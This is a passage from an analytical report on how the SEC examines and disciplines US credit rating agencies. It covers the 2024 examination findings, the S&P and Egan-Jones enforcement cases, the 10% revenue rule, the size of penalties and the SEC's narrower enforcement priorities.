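Some findings could go in more than one row of the table. For example, one medium-sized agency adjusted a quantitative factor beyond the range its published methodology allowed and did not record why. The table counts this finding under records because staff criticised the missing explanation, but it could also count as a departure from the methodology.

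Only six of the 25 findings directly concern conflicts of interest: two on securities ownership, one on sales influence, two on other conflict controls, and one on pay. Most of the rest concern carelessness, which can make a rating wrong without making it favourable to the client.

### The three most serious cases

At one large agency, several analysts still owned securities that the agency's policies required them to sell. One voted on the rating of an issuer whose securities the analyst owned, which SEC rules prohibit. The agency itself reported the vote to SEC staff, convened a new committee, and suspended and eventually dismissed the analyst. It then checked the holdings of analysts it hired in 2022 and 2023, and of a sample of those who changed practice groups in 2022. It said it found no one else who voted while owning shares in the company under review. It also introduced automated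 tools and hired more compliance staff.

An analyst who owns a company's shares or bonds usually gains from a higher rating, so any temptation was probably to rate the company too high. It is unclear whether this affected the rating, because the analyst had one vote among several and the SEC did not report whether the new committee reached a different grade.

In the second case, a medium-sized agency rated an entity for about five years without using one of the methodologies that applied to it. Several committees reviewed the rating during that time without noticing the error. The chair of a 2023 committee caught it, and the agency reported it to the SEC. The agency said it had disciplined some of those involved. It now requires a senior analyst to attest that committee materials are complete, and it requires more people to vote on each rating in the affected areas.

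SEC staff had also examined this agency in each of those years without finding the error. They could easily have missed it because agencies have so many ratings. The smallest of the medium-sized agencies had 8,349 ratings outstanding at the end of 2023. If examiners had read 100 randomly chosen files there each year, they would have had about a 6% chance of opening a particular one at least once in five years. At the largest, with 63,437 ratings, the chance would have been under 1%. Risk-based selection makes examiners more likely to open the files of ratings that look risky, but this one may have looked routine. An examiner who opened the right file would still have had to notice that something was missing.

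In the remaining case, the small agency's sales employee mentioned earlier talked to an analyst about the need to take certain actions on numerous ratings. The agency then convened an unscheduled, expedited committee to act on them. Staff inferred that the employee had sought to influence the ratings. They considered this a form of taking part in determining ratings, which the rules forbid for anyone who sells them.

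The agency disputed that inference, but outside lawyers investigated. The agency's independent directors then sent the employee a warning letter, ordered more training, tightened its policies and increased its compliance staff.

The SEC did not say whether the actions were upgrades, downgrades or something else. The employee may have had an innocent reason for pressing analysts to act, such as a batch of overdue reviews. The rule is still sensible, because an analyst who hears from a senior colleague in sales has to guess what that colleague wants, and will often guess whatever pleases the client.

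The same small agency accounted for six of the year's 25 findings, and some of the others make the episode look worse. The agency required analysts, but not others who took part in determining ratings, to attest that they had no conflicts of interest. It gave examiners incomplete or inaccurate records. Its independent directors, who oversaw the response to the sales incident, had been attending some of its rating committees, so they were not well placed to judge later whether someone had interfered with those ratings. The agency had no adequate policies for the conflicts this could create.

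### Smaller findings that could still affect ratings

Like the medium-sized agency, a large agency had no record of why it departed from its model, in this case when rating an asset-backed security. It then reviewed other committees and found more gaps in documentation. The SEC did not say in either case whether the final rating was above or below the model's. The direction of an override is the most important fact for judging bias, because honest adjustments should go both ways, while a committee that wanted to please clients would mostly adjust upwards.

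SEC staff found weak surveillance at one small agency. It kept ratings in place although the financial information it needed to monitor them had been missing for three quarters, longer than its own practice allowed, and it did not complete some annual reviews on time. Such lapses probably favour issuers, because a company whose finances have improved has every reason to ask for a new review, while a company in decline can say nothing and keep its old rating.

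An analyst at a large agency sent an issuer a draft report that inadvertently revealed a rating action under consideration before the committee had met. SEC staff treated this as a failure to protect confidential information, which someone could trade on. Such a disclosure also gives the issuer a chance to argue against a downgrade before the committee votes. The other two confidentiality findings raised less concern about independence: independent directors at one large and one medium-sized agency had used personal email accounts for agency business.

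At one medium-sized agency, users of ratings could complain anonymously in theory but would have struggled to work out how. Another had no adequate procedure for handling its own employees' complaints about ratings, models and methodologies. These gaps matter more than most of the paperwork problems, because an analyst's colleagues are the people most likely to know that a manager pressured the analyst, and examiners use tips, among other things, to decide where to look.

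One large agency also published incomplete rating histories. For several years it left out a significant number of ratings in one category, and for several months it left out many in another. A small agency made a similar mistake for two months. Since the SEC's examiners are not allowed to judge whether ratings are any good, that job falls to outside researchers, who need to know which rating each agency gave each bond and when. If the missing ratings differ from the rest, a study that relies on these histories could reach the wrong conclusion about how accurate an agency's ratings are.

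### Problems that keep coming back

Failures to follow methodologies have been the most persistent problem, and SEC staff found them in 2011, 2013, 2018 and 2024. An agency can apply its methodology correctly to thousands of ratings and still misapply it to a few, so examiners will probably keep finding some failures. The causes in 2024 seem fairly mundane. The agency whose methodology went missing for five years also skipped required analyses on certain ratings because its employees had put the instruments in the wrong category.

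Commercial influence has been nearly as persistent, and ordinary causes explain it less well. In 2008 participants in the rating process could still discuss fees. In 2013 four agencies had not separated analysts from the business side. The December 2014 report made recommendations on conflicts of interest related to the agencies' business operations, according to Bond Case Briefs' *SEC Issues Annual Staff Report on Examination Results of Credit Ratings Agencies* (2015). In 2023 staff criticised a small agency's system for measuring analysts' performance, and the sales employee's message followed in 2024.

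The performance system is arguably the most troubling of these. In the staff's view, it encouraged analysts to produce ratings as quickly as possible without regard to quality, and it appeared designed to achieve sales and marketing objectives. A performance target affects every rating an analyst works on, not just those mentioned in a salesperson's message, and it does so without anyone sending a message that would leave a trace.

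SEC staff also found that an agency had delayed downgrading several structured finance deals to give the issuers time to restructure them and avoid the lower rating, according to GlobalCapital's *SEC Cites Compliance Concerns At Credit Raters*. Until the issuers finished, investors who used the published ratings were relying on grades the agency no longer believed, although the agency might argue that investors also benefited if the restructuring added protection for them. This is about as close as the examination reports come to showing that an agency kept a rating too high because a lower one would have annoyed issuers.

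SEC examiners reported findings about securities ownership at a medium-sized agency in 2023 and a large one in 2024. A rise in such findings could easily reflect better detection. Agencies increasingly monitor their employees' brokerage accounts, which makes prohibited shareholdings far easier to detect than asking analysts about them.

The public cannot tell from the SEC's reports how often the same agency repeats a failing. Staff list the agencies in random order within each size group, so "Large NRSRO #1" in one report may not be "Large NRSRO #1" in the next. Examiners criticised a large agency's rating histories in both 2023 and 2024. Either one agency was slow to fix a known problem, or two of the three largest agencies had published incomplete records.

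### How many problems agencies fix

Agencies seem to fix most of what examiners criticise, at least to the satisfaction of SEC staff. When staff finished the 2024 examinations, only one recommendation from before 2023 remained open. Staff had not yet decided whether another four, from 2023, had been addressed, because the agency was still working on its remedy or staff needed more information. Staff did not say how many recommendations they had made in total, so the share that agencies fixed cannot be calculated from these figures.

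A small agency had still not adequately carried out the 2022 recommendation. SEC staff had asked it to improve how it checked data quality, vetted new transactions and obtained information about issuers. They later judged that its changes would not stop it from issuing more ratings without understanding the material facts. This is a basic failing, and more serious for investors than most of those on the 2024 list.

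The four undecided cases show how hard it can be to tell when a problem is fixed. The small agency abolished the performance system that SEC staff had objected to, and its board promised to take a more active part in assessing what resources the agency needed. A year later, staff could see that the board was paying more attention, but they still observed apparent deficiencies that could affect the integrity of the agency's ratings. It is much harder to tell whether the agency had removed the commercial pressure behind the system than whether it had removed the system itself.

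Another undecided case involved an agency that appeared not to comply with parts of an SEC order. It changed some of its policies, and staff were still evaluating the changes. In 2024 staff again found that an agency appeared not to comply with an order. They left this finding out of the numbered list and did not disclose even the agency's size group. Investors learned less about this finding than about any other, though they would clearly want to know if a registered agency had disregarded an SEC order.

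### Has compliance improved?

Private Banker International quoted Thomas Butler, then director of the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings, as saying that "vigilant oversight is improving compliance". According to Lange's *SEC Issues Annual Report on Credit Rating Agencies* (2015), the 2015 reports described better accountability, controls and governance at the agencies. The 2018 examination report was more mixed. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus* (2018) noted procedural improvements in it, but also agencies that had not followed their own ratings criteria.

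Butler was assessing the work of Butler's own office, so the claim needs other support. The best available is probably a comparison of 2013 with 2024, since ten agencies were registered in both years:

| Problem | Agencies in 2013 | Agencies in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate records | 9 | 3 |
| Methodology not followed | 6 | 1 or 2 |
| Sales and analysis not kept apart | 4 | 1 |

The figure for methodologies is a range because it depends on how one counts the agency that made the unexplained adjustment. All three numbers fell by at least two thirds, and I expect some of the decline is real.

 

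Part of the fall may come from how SEC staff count errors. In 2024 they left out isolated and minor clerical errors. If the 2013 figures included such errors, the number of agencies with poor records would have dropped even if no agency had changed its practices. Staff also define their terms "for purposes of" each report, so they can change what counts as a serious or minor finding from one report to the next.

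Other changes raise the number of findings. Bond Case Briefs noted that by December 2014 examiners were looking at information technology, cybersecurity and certain rating activities, as well as the eight areas Congress had listed. The SEC also adopted new rules for the agencies in 2014, which gave examiners more possible violations to find. In 2024, for example, one large agency's procedures failed to meet the rule on publishing notice of errors in its methodologies.

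The number of breaches found depends on both how many the agencies commit and how likely each one is to be detected, so it can rise even when conduct improves. For example, if agencies commit 100 breaches in a year and examiners or compliance staff detect 10% of them, there will be 10 findings. If the agencies later commit only 50 breaches, but better monitoring raises the detection rate to 30%, there will be 15 findings.

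The agencies themselves reported two of the three material deficiencies in 2024. An agency that buys software to monitor its analysts' accounts will discover violations that a less careful agency misses, and if it is honest it will report them. A clean record can therefore mean either that an agency behaves well or that it is not looking for violations.

The number of findings is also a poor measure of the number of errors. One 2024 finding covers a single security, while another covers various faulty disclosure forms, some of which gave the wrong rating or named the wrong entity. Adjusting for the number of ratings does not help much either, because most findings concern policies that apply to a whole agency, such as its complaints procedure. The large agencies had about 0.35 findings for every 100,000 ratings outstanding and the small ones about 46, but the averages per agency were almost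 the same: 2.3 for the large agencies, 2.7 for the medium-sized and 2.5 for the small.

### Should the SEC name the agencies?

Frank Partnoy, a law professor and longtime critic of the rating agencies, has argued that the SEC's oversight is ineffective partly because its examination reports withhold agencies' names. Agencies say that their reputation keeps them honest, but an anonymous finding cannot damage the reputation of the agency responsible. In Partnoy's view, the SEC's findings could discipline agencies if the reports named them.

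Anonymity leaves some of the penalty in place, because there are only three large agencies and readers may think a little less of all of them, but much of it falls on the wrong firms. Suppose investors would take $30 million of business away from a large agency if they knew it had let analysts vote on companies they owned. If they know only that one of the three did so, and blame each equally, the guilty agency and its two innocent rivals lose $10 million each. A control that costs $15 million and would have prevented the breach is therefore worth buying only if the SEC publishes names.

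There are still good reasons for confidentiality. No judge or commissioner has tested the findings, and the small agency with the sales employee disputed the most important part of the finding against it. If the SEC had named it, the agency would have suffered much of the punishment before it could formally defend itself, and it would probably have fought over every sentence of the report.

Naming agencies could also make them less forthcoming. The large agency reported its analyst's vote to the SEC, and the medium-sized agency reported the missing methodology. Both might have hesitated if they had expected newspapers to name them the following January. Examiners would then have to find more of these problems themselves, and the missing methodology shows how hard that can be.

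Anonymous reports also have some value to the agencies. Sidley's *U.S. SEC Office of Credit Ratings Publishes Annual Staff Report* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, recommended that year's report as one of the best guides to the examiners' current priorities. A compliance officer who reads that examiners criticised a rival's treatment of brokerage accounts can check for the same problem at their own agency without knowing the rival's name.

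The effect of Partnoy's remedy depends largely on whether an agency with a bad reputation would lose business. Issuers choose the agency, and an issuer may not mind weak controls if the ratings are generous. The penalty would have to come from investors, many of whom must use particular agencies' ratings whatever they think of those agencies. The remedy may therefore be weaker than it looks, at least for the three agencies that investors find hardest to avoid.

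In a recent public order, the SEC cited its examination findings on Egan-Jones but did not describe them, so investors could not judge how serious they were. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reported the SEC's doubts the next day. After the SEC turned down its application, Egan-Jones said that its work for clients was continuing without interruption and that it kept its recognition from the US insurance regulators' association. This statement is limited evidence that the publicity did not harm its business, because a company would say that in any case and clients may still leave.

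The case for confidentiality is convincing for a new finding that the agency disputes, or for a breach that the agency reported itself. It hardly seems to apply to the small agency that had still not corrected its 2022 failing in 2024, since that agency had already had two years to answer or correct the finding in private. The SEC could keep first findings anonymous and name only agencies that leave a serious finding uncorrected for a full examination cycle. This would protect agencies that cooperate and give the others a reason to do so.

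## What SEC enforcement orders show

In an SEC enforcement order, the Commission names the rating agency, describes what it did and sets the penalty, whereas examination findings are the opinions of SEC staff about unnamed agencies. The SEC issued 23 disciplinary orders against rating agencies between 2010 and September 2024 and had issued no more as of January 2026. The most detailed orders describe analysts working under commercial pressure years after Congress passed Dodd-Frank.

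### The orders since 2010

This table counts the disciplinary orders in the SEC's index. It leaves out orders against individuals and proceedings over whether to register an agency.

| Agency | Orders | Years |
|---|---|---|
| S&P | 5 | 2015 (three), 2022, 2024 |
| DBRS | 4 | 2015, 2021, 2023 (two) |
| KBRA, including its predecessor LACE | 4 | 2010, 2020 (two), 2023 |
| Moody's | 3 | 2018 (two), 2024 |
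| Egan-Jones | 2 | 2013, 2022 |
| Fitch, A.M. Best, Demotech, HR Ratings | 1 each | 2024 |
| Morningstar (no longer registered separately) | 1 | 2020 |

Ten agencies appeared in the SEC's *Current NRSROs* in September 2024, and only Japan Credit Rating Agency had no disciplinary order against it.

The cases against S&P and Egan-Jones cover most kinds of misconduct and a wide range of sanctions:

| Date | Agency | Type of case | Conduct | Sanction |
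|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2013 | Egan-Jones | Registration | Alleged misstatements in its application to rate asset-backed and government securities | Lost both classes, with a right to reapply after 18 months |
| Jan 2015 | S&P | Methodology | Rated commercial mortgage securities with a looser method than the one it had published | $35 million penalty, $6.2 million of gains repaid, one-year ban from new ratings of these securities |
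| Jan 2015 | S&P | Methodology | Published a misleading study in support of new criteria | $15 million penalty, censure |
| Jan 2015 | S&P | Internal controls | Monitored about 150 residential mortgage deals with lower loss assumptions than it had published | $1 million penalty, censure |
| June 2022 | Egan-Jones | Conflict of interest | Broke the rule against rating a client that supplies 10% or more of revenue | Order to cease and desist, other remedial sanctions |
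| Nov 2022 | S&P | Conflict of interest | Let commercial staff press analysts over a rating | $2.5 million penalty, censure, ratings withdrawn |
| Sept 2024 | S&P | Recordkeeping | Broke recordkeeping rules, in an inquiry into messages outside official channels | $20 million penalty |

Only two of these seven cases legally count as conflicts of interest, but commercial motives played a part in more of them. Both of S&P's methodology cases began with its efforts to win back business.

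None of the S&P cases clearly began with an annual examination. S&P reported the 2015 internal-controls case and the 2022 case to the SEC, and the 2024 case came out of an industry-wide investigation. When it announced the 2015 cases, the SEC (2015) thanked six members of the Office of Credit Ratings (OCR) for working with its enforcement lawyers, but did not say how the investigation started.

### S&P's commercial mortgage ratings

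The 2015 cases involved securities backed by pools of commercial property loans. One of the main figures used to rate such securities is the debt service coverage ratio, which is a property's income divided by the yearly payments on its loan. A higher ratio makes the loan look safer.

S&P's published method used a cautious estimate of those payments: the actual amount or a figure from a standard table, whichever was higher. In 2010, after losing business, S&P's commercial mortgage group began using the average of that higher figure and the actual payments, according to SEC Actions, a legal website.

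Suppose a property earns $1.2 million a year and secures a $10 million loan. The actual payments are 6% of the loan each year, but the published method uses the table's 8%, or $800,000, so the ratio of income to payments is 1.5. The new method assumes payments of $700,000, which raises the ratio to about 1.71. A bank that needed a ratio of 1.5 could now lend about $11.4 million against the same property.

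S&P used the new method to rate six deals in 2011 and to give preliminary ratings to two more, but it kept telling investors that it used the old one. In July it gave a preliminary AAA to bonds even though the layers below them would absorb losses of only up to 14.5% of the pool. Its published 2009 criteria had given 19% as the level for a typical pool. Investors questioned the rating, and S&P withdrew both preliminary ratings and lost much of its business in new deals.

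Investors therefore punished S&P more than three years before the SEC did. They could do so because they could see the cushion and compare it with a published benchmark. S&P's own controls were less effective, and Mondaq's *S&P Receives a One Year Suspension for MBS Ratings Misconduct* reported that the SEC sanctioned S&P partly for failing to maintain accurate records and controls. When senior managers discovered the averaging, S&P announced that the other ratings were consistent with its definitions but did not mention the change of method.

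The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2015) describes S&P's attempt to return to the market in 2012. S&P proposed new criteria with a target cushion of about 20% for AAA bonds. It also published a study suggesting that commercial mortgages had lost about 20% in conditions like those of the Great Depression, which would mean that AAA bonds with that cushion could survive similar conditions.

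The senior criteria officer who did the research first calculated losses above 50%. After more work he settled on about 29.5% and asked in his notes how to reconcile this with the 20% benchmark. He then talked to the group that would be rating the deals, and excluded defaulted loans that had taken more than three years to resolve, which had many of the worst losses. The study also included mortgages from as early as 1900, many of which the Depression had not affected, and discounted losses in a way that made them look smaller. With these choices, the result supported the 20% benchmark.

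The officer complained repeatedly as the mortgage group removed information from the study, and told a confidant that it had become a "sales pitch". Yet in a later self-evaluation he praised his part in it and wrote of the need to balance "the best theoretical solution and the best business solution". The SEC found that S&P either knew the article was misleading or was reckless in not knowing. S&P neither admitted nor denied this finding.

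This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from the researcher's own notes at the time. It also complicates the usual account of the issuer-pays model, in which agencies compete by being lenient. S&P had lost investors' trust, and issuers had little use for a AAA rating that investors doubted, so S&P needed to look strict. Concern for its reputation did constrain S&P, as defenders of the agencies would predict, but S&P responded partly by exaggerating the evidence for its new standard.

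The SEC could object to the study because the study misled people. It did not find that a 20% cushion was too small, which would have been an awkward judgement to make given the 2006 ban on regulating methodologies. The SEC also found that S&P had described the criteria inaccurately. When S&P tested them on eight deals that fitted its description of a typical one, the AAA cushions averaged 18.8% and went as low as 14.8%. S&P rated about 25 deals under the new criteria between October 2012 and June 2014.

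The third case shows the effect of the ban more clearly. S&P's published criteria assumed that older prime mortgages would lose 40% of their value on default. Its analysts thought this too harsh for 15-year loans and usually assumed 20%. S&P multiplied this figure by the expected default rate, so the change halved the estimated loss, for example from 4% of the pool to 2% if 10% of loans were expected to default.

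S&P's highest criteria board later concluded that the lower assumption was right in the vast majority of cases. The SEC still imposed a $1 million penalty because S&P had changed its assumptions without publishing the change, following its own procedures or keeping complete records.

S&P paid more than $58 million to settle the three SEC cases and another $19 million to the attorneys general of New York and Massachusetts. The three cases were the SEC's first enforcement actions against a major rating agency. The SEC also brought a case against Barbara Duka, the former head of S&P's commercial mortgage group, accusing her of misrepresenting how S&P calculated the coverage ratio.

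### Commercial pressure at S&P in 2017

The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022) gives a nearly hour-by-hour account of one rating. In July 2017 an issuer hired S&P and several other agencies to rate securities backed by jumbo mortgages, which are too large for the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. S&P had not rated such a deal in more than two years, and an employee on its commercial side called the job a "big win".

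S&P's analysts told the issuer that the safest bonds needed a cushion of at least 0.60% for a AAA rating, and the deal provided 0.65%. On August 4 the analysts discovered that they had miscalculated the minimum. It was 0.75%, so the deal fell short by 0.10 percentage points.

By then the issuer had sold 92% of the offering. It told S&P's commercial staff that if the ratings changed, it would drop S&P from the deal and stop using it for mortgage securities. Over the next five days, the commercial staff sent the analysts many emails and meeting requests and held several calls with them.

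As a safeguard for such contacts, S&P had compliance officers screen the emails and listen to the calls. One officer deleted a sentence warning that the problem had "major ramifications" for S&P's return to the market, but another then sent the analysts the full version. The same thing happened with a second email on August 9.

To make up the shortfall, the issuer proposed a clause that would redirect payments to protect the safest bonds if the economy worsened enough. On August 7 the analysts accepted that the clause was enough, but they changed their minds the next day, and the issuer threatened to sue. The analysts worked through the night on new scenarios, and S&P's chief credit officer asked whether they had run one "to find the 10", meaning the missing 0.10 percentage points.

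The clause would protect the bonds if at least a modest downturn came within 15 years. S&P's official forecasts looked only three to five years ahead, so the analysts did their own research and concluded from past business cycles that such a downturn would probably come. The committee unanimously approved the AAA rating shortly before the issuer priced the deal.

An internal review group objected that the analysts had been inconsistent. The analysts assumed a downturn when testing the clause, where it helped the rating, but a milder economy when estimating the losses the bonds had to withstand. But the group decided that the analysts had not misapplied S&P's criteria. A final committee with new members heard both sides and again approved the ratings unanimously.

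The SEC did not establish that the pressure changed the rating, and it did not have to. Its rule forbids an agency to issue a rating if someone involved in sales tries to influence it, even if the attempt fails. This is sensible because nobody can know what would have happened that week without the phone calls. Even without them, an honest analyst who had made an embarrassing mistake might have worked all night to find those ten hundredths.

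S&P Global (2022), the agency's parent company, emphasised that the case involved a single transaction and that S&P had neither admitted nor denied the allegations. S&P had also changed its rules. While analysts are working on a new rating, commercial staff may now discuss it only with certain senior analytical managers, and only with compliance officers present. This change probably does more to protect analysts' independence than the fine, but it resulted from S&P's internal investigation, and the SEC's order came more than five years after the rating.

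### The 2024 recordkeeping orders

On September 3, 2024, the SEC issued orders against six agencies: A.M. Best, Demotech, Fitch, HR Ratings, Moody's and S&P. The orders followed an industry-wide investigation into "off-channel" communications, which are business messages that employees send through personal phones or apps and that their firm does not keep. S&P's penalty was $20 million (S&P Global, 2024), eight times what it had paid over the 2017 rating.

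Those amounts seem the wrong way round if a penalty is meant to reflect the danger to ratings, because the recordkeeping charges S&P settled do not imply that anyone discussed a rating improperly. But records matter more for rating agencies than for most firms. The SEC could reconstruct the events of August 2017 because S&P's commercial staff used company email. If they had texted the analysts instead, examiners would have found only a file with a documented argument for a AAA rating and two unanimous votes.

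The penalty was also ordinary for its time. Other financial firms were paying penalties for the same kind of violation. According to RegAlert, there have been 95 such cases since the 2022 fiscal year, with penalties totaling $2.3 billion, an average of about $24 million. The amount S&P paid is therefore weak evidence of how seriously the SEC took misconduct in ratings.

### The 10% rule

Most SEC rules on conflicts of interest let an agency keep a conflict if the agency manages and discloses it. The SEC prohibits some conflicts outright, including dependence on one client. An agency may not issue or maintain a rating solicited by a client that supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the last financial year.

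If an agency has revenue of $20 million, including $1.8 million (9%) from one client, another $300,000 of ratings for that client would raise its share to 10.3% ($2.1 million of $20.3 million). If the year ends that way, the agency may not issue or maintain ratings that the client solicits. The agency could have accepted only about $222,000 of extra work from the client before reaching the 10% limit.

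When the SEC adopted the rule in 2007, it called 10% a "very high" threshold. It reasoned that a client providing that much of an agency's income could exert substantial influence, and that the agency would struggle to stay impartial when it risked losing that income. Some commenters wanted agencies to manage this conflict instead, but the SEC disagreed.

The rule does little to restrain the largest agencies. Suppose an agency has annual revenue of $3 billion, including $100 million from rating commercial mortgage securities, and one bank supplies $40 million of that $100 million. The bank accounts for 1.3% of the agency's revenue, far below the limit, but 40% of the revenue of the group that rates its deals. The group's managers have much the same reason to please the bank as the owner of a small agency that relied on it would. S&P's commercial mortgage group changed its method after its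 own business declined.

The limit can be an obstacle to growth for small agencies, and the SEC has sometimes waived it. In 2008 it gave temporary exemptions to LACE and Realpoint, which had earned the revenue that exceeded the limit before the rule existed. It later exempted their successors, KBRA and Morningstar, and extended each exemption twice. The successors were moving into commercial mortgage securities, a market with so few arrangers that a new agency would almost inevitably depend on some of them. The SEC accepted this dependence to increase competition with the large agencies.

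### The Egan-Jones cases

Egan-Jones registered with the SEC in December 2007 and extended its registration to asset-backed and government securities a year later. In April 2012 the SEC charged the firm and its president, Sean Egan, over alleged misrepresentations and omissions in the application for those two classes, according to GlobalCapital's *SEC Charges Rater For Misrepresenting ABS*. They settled in January 2013. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Temporarily Bars Major NRSRO from Rating ABS issuers* reported that both agreed to an 18-month bar. Egan-Jones lost its registration in the two classes, and Egan could not work for any agency registered in them.

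The bar has lasted far longer than 18 months. The SEC's *Administrative Proceeding File No. 3-18580* lists a registration proceeding that the SEC opened in July 2018 and dismissed that November. Egan-Jones did not regain registration in the classes. In June 2022 the SEC found that Egan-Jones had wilfully violated the 10% rule and ordered it not to violate the rule again. Egan-Jones settled without admitting or denying the findings.

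Egan-Jones soon came close to the limit again. In November 2025 a client, an insurance company, asked for an unusually large number of ratings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026). Egan-Jones projected that the client would supply more than 10% of the year's revenue. This time the firm asked for an exemption, arguing that it would promote competition and the quality of ratings.

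On March 23, 2026, the SEC (2026) refused Egan-Jones's request for an exemption from the rule. It wrote that the firm had worked under the rule since 2007 and should have had procedures for complying with it. Unlike KBRA and Morningstar, the SEC said, Egan-Jones already had a varied business in a market with many possible clients. The firm had called its request unusual and unlikely to recur, and the SEC reasoned from this that a rule that constrained the firm only once would hardly stop it from growing.

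The SEC's most convincing reason was that Egan-Jones mainly issues private ratings. KBRA and Morningstar had published theirs, often alongside other agencies' ratings, so investors could spot a suspiciously high grade. A favour to a large client would be much harder to notice in a private rating.

On the same day, the SEC opened the proceeding over the two classes and cited its examination findings on Egan-Jones. This is the clearest public example of such findings counting in a licensing decision. In its order, the SEC also questioned when the firm had begun issuing ratings in those classes. The 2012 charges similarly concerned what the firm had told the SEC in an application. On August 12, the SEC declined to register the firm in either class.

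Egan-Jones has defended itself throughout, and publicly criticised the decision on the exemption. Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026) quoted a letter in which Egan wrote that more than 10% of employees worked on compliance and governance, and that the firm had strengthened board oversight. After the August refusal, Egan-Jones said it had applied at clients' request and cited its early warnings about Enron, WorldCom and Lehman Brothers.

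Those warnings are more relevant to its judgement than to the SEC's concern about resources. *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that about 25 analysts at the firm issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025. That is about 128 per analyst, or one every two working days. Egan compares the firm to Tesla, and it may well have found a faster way to work, but because these ratings are private, outsiders have little means of checking whether the analysts are efficient or rushed.

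### How often findings lead to sanctions

SEC staff reported 25 findings from their 2024 examinations, more than the total number of disciplinary orders the SEC had issued against rating agencies since 2010. The comparison is rough, since one order can cover several breaches and staff count minor failings as findings. Still, an agency that receives a finding can expect to write a plan to address it but will rarely face a public penalty.

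The serious findings are a better test. In 2024 the SEC found that an analyst had voted on the rating of a company whose securities the analyst owned, and that a sales employee at a small agency had appeared to press for rating actions. By early January 2026 it had issued no disciplinary order over either. One could still come, given how long the 2022 case against S&P took. If none does, the small agency will have paid no penalty and the public will not learn its name, although S&P paid $2.5 million for broadly similar conduct.

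There are reasonable grounds for restraint. Both agencies took action, and the analyst's employer had itself reported the vote. S&P paid $1 million and $2.5 million in the cases it reported, compared with $35 million for the averaging it had hidden from investors. The conduct also differed, so the gap doesn't show how much self-reporting reduced the penalties, but it suggests that reporting may lead to lower ones. That incentive is useful because inspectors can read only a small fraction of the files and need agencies to report their own violations.

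### Are the penalties large enough?

Penalties are tiny compared with a large agency's revenue. The three largest agencies together earned over $6 billion in 2007. If S&P's share was about a third, or $2 billion a year, its 2015 settlements with the SEC cost it about eleven days of revenue, the 2024 penalty less than four days, and the 2022 penalty eleven hours. These estimates probably overstate the penalties relative to revenue, because S&P is likely to have grown since 2007.

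An agency deciding whether to bend a rating would compare the penalty with what it stands to gain from that rating, so revenue is the wrong measure for judging deterrence. In the averaging case, S&P had to give up $6.2 million of gains and pay another $35 million, for a total of $41.2 million. Assuming $6.2 million was its whole gain, breaking the rules would have been profitable on average only if the chance of being caught was below 15% (6.2 divided by 41.2).

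It is hard to say whether the real chance is above or below 15%, because nobody knows how many cases go undetected. S&P had been rating about 14 of these deals a year, so the one-year ban also cost it about $14 million in fees if each deal brought in about $1 million, as the repayment for six deals suggests. The ban also gave issuers a year to get used to other agencies.

The 2022 penalty of $2.5 million looks weaker by this measure. S&P's commercial staff valued the 2017 deal mostly as a way back into the market, and called it a "significant breakthrough" with the issuer. A few years of repeat business could easily be worth more than the penalty. Critics such as Partnoy, who thinks the SEC has imposed minimal discipline on the agencies, have a stronger case here than with the 2015 orders.

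### Do small agencies bear too much of the burden?

The three large agencies received nine of the 23 orders, an average of three each. The eight smaller agencies received the other 14, an average of fewer than two each. This count treats LACE and KBRA as one agency and includes Japan Credit Rating Agency, which received none. Relative to revenue, however, the large agencies received fewer orders than the smaller ones, with over 90% of the industry's revenue but only 39% of the orders. Neither comparison proves unfairness. Every agency needs a full set of controls however few ratings it issues, so breaches would not be expected to rise in proportion to revenue.

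The harshest sanction fell on a small firm, Egan-Jones, which has been out of two entire classes of ratings for more than 13 years. By comparison, S&P misled investors about how it rated commercial mortgage securities and had to stop rating new ones for a year. The SEC can reasonably reply that an agency that misleads it in an application undermines the registration system, and that Egan-Jones later broke the 10% rule too.

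Even if every decision were fair, the SEC would have more leverage over small agencies than over large ones. A small agency needs the SEC's permission to expand, while the large agencies already have their registrations. The SEC could in principle revoke a large agency's registration, but thousands of investors and issuers depend on its ratings, so the threat is hard to believe.

### The SEC's narrower priorities

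SEC enforcement changed direction in 2025 under a new chairman, Paul Atkins. Cahill's *SEC Enforcement 2025 in Review* describes a "back-to-basics" approach that puts fraud ahead of technical violations, and Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) sums it up as "quality over quantity". Atkins complained that some past recordkeeping cases had used more resources than any harm to investors justified, and the SEC has stopped pursuing firms over off-channel messages.

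According to the law firm Nutter (2026), the SEC now prefers, in suitable cases, to resolve purely technical compliance violations without enforcement. Another Nutter update (2026) reports that in May 2026 the SEC ended its policy, in place since 1972, of settling only with firms that agreed not to deny its allegations in public, so a rating agency can now pay a penalty and still tell its clients that it did nothing wrong.

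The change has some merit. S&P paid $20 million under the 2024 orders, though the SEC did not show that any investor had lost money, and pursuing text messages leaves enforcement lawyers less time for fraud. But Hodgkins, in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, argued that enforcement had fallen drastically and that the SEC was abandoning its decades-old practice of enforcing preventive rules. Hodgkins is a lawyer at Covington, a firm that does not obviously benefit from this argument.

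The objection applies especially to rating agencies, because most of their rules are preventive. An agency can break the 10% rule even if the client never asks for a favour, and the rule on sales staff even if no rating changes. The SEC needs such rules because it is not allowed to judge the ratings themselves and so can seldom prove that a conflict harmed anyone. Of the seven orders against S&P and Egan-Jones, the two over commercial mortgage methods fit the new priorities well. The 2022 case against S&P has the best evidence of commercial pressure on a particular rating, but it fits poorly because the SEC proved neither fraud nor a changed rating.

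The SEC still refused Egan-Jones the exemption and the two classes in 2026, while it was narrowing its enforcement priorities. Licensing decisions do not depend on those priorities, so examination findings can still hurt an agency that wants the SEC's permission for something. S&P, Moody's and Fitch have much less to ask for, so for them the narrower priorities probably mean that a conflict of interest without fraud will end in a private letter and a remedial plan.

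## What ESMA has fined agencies for

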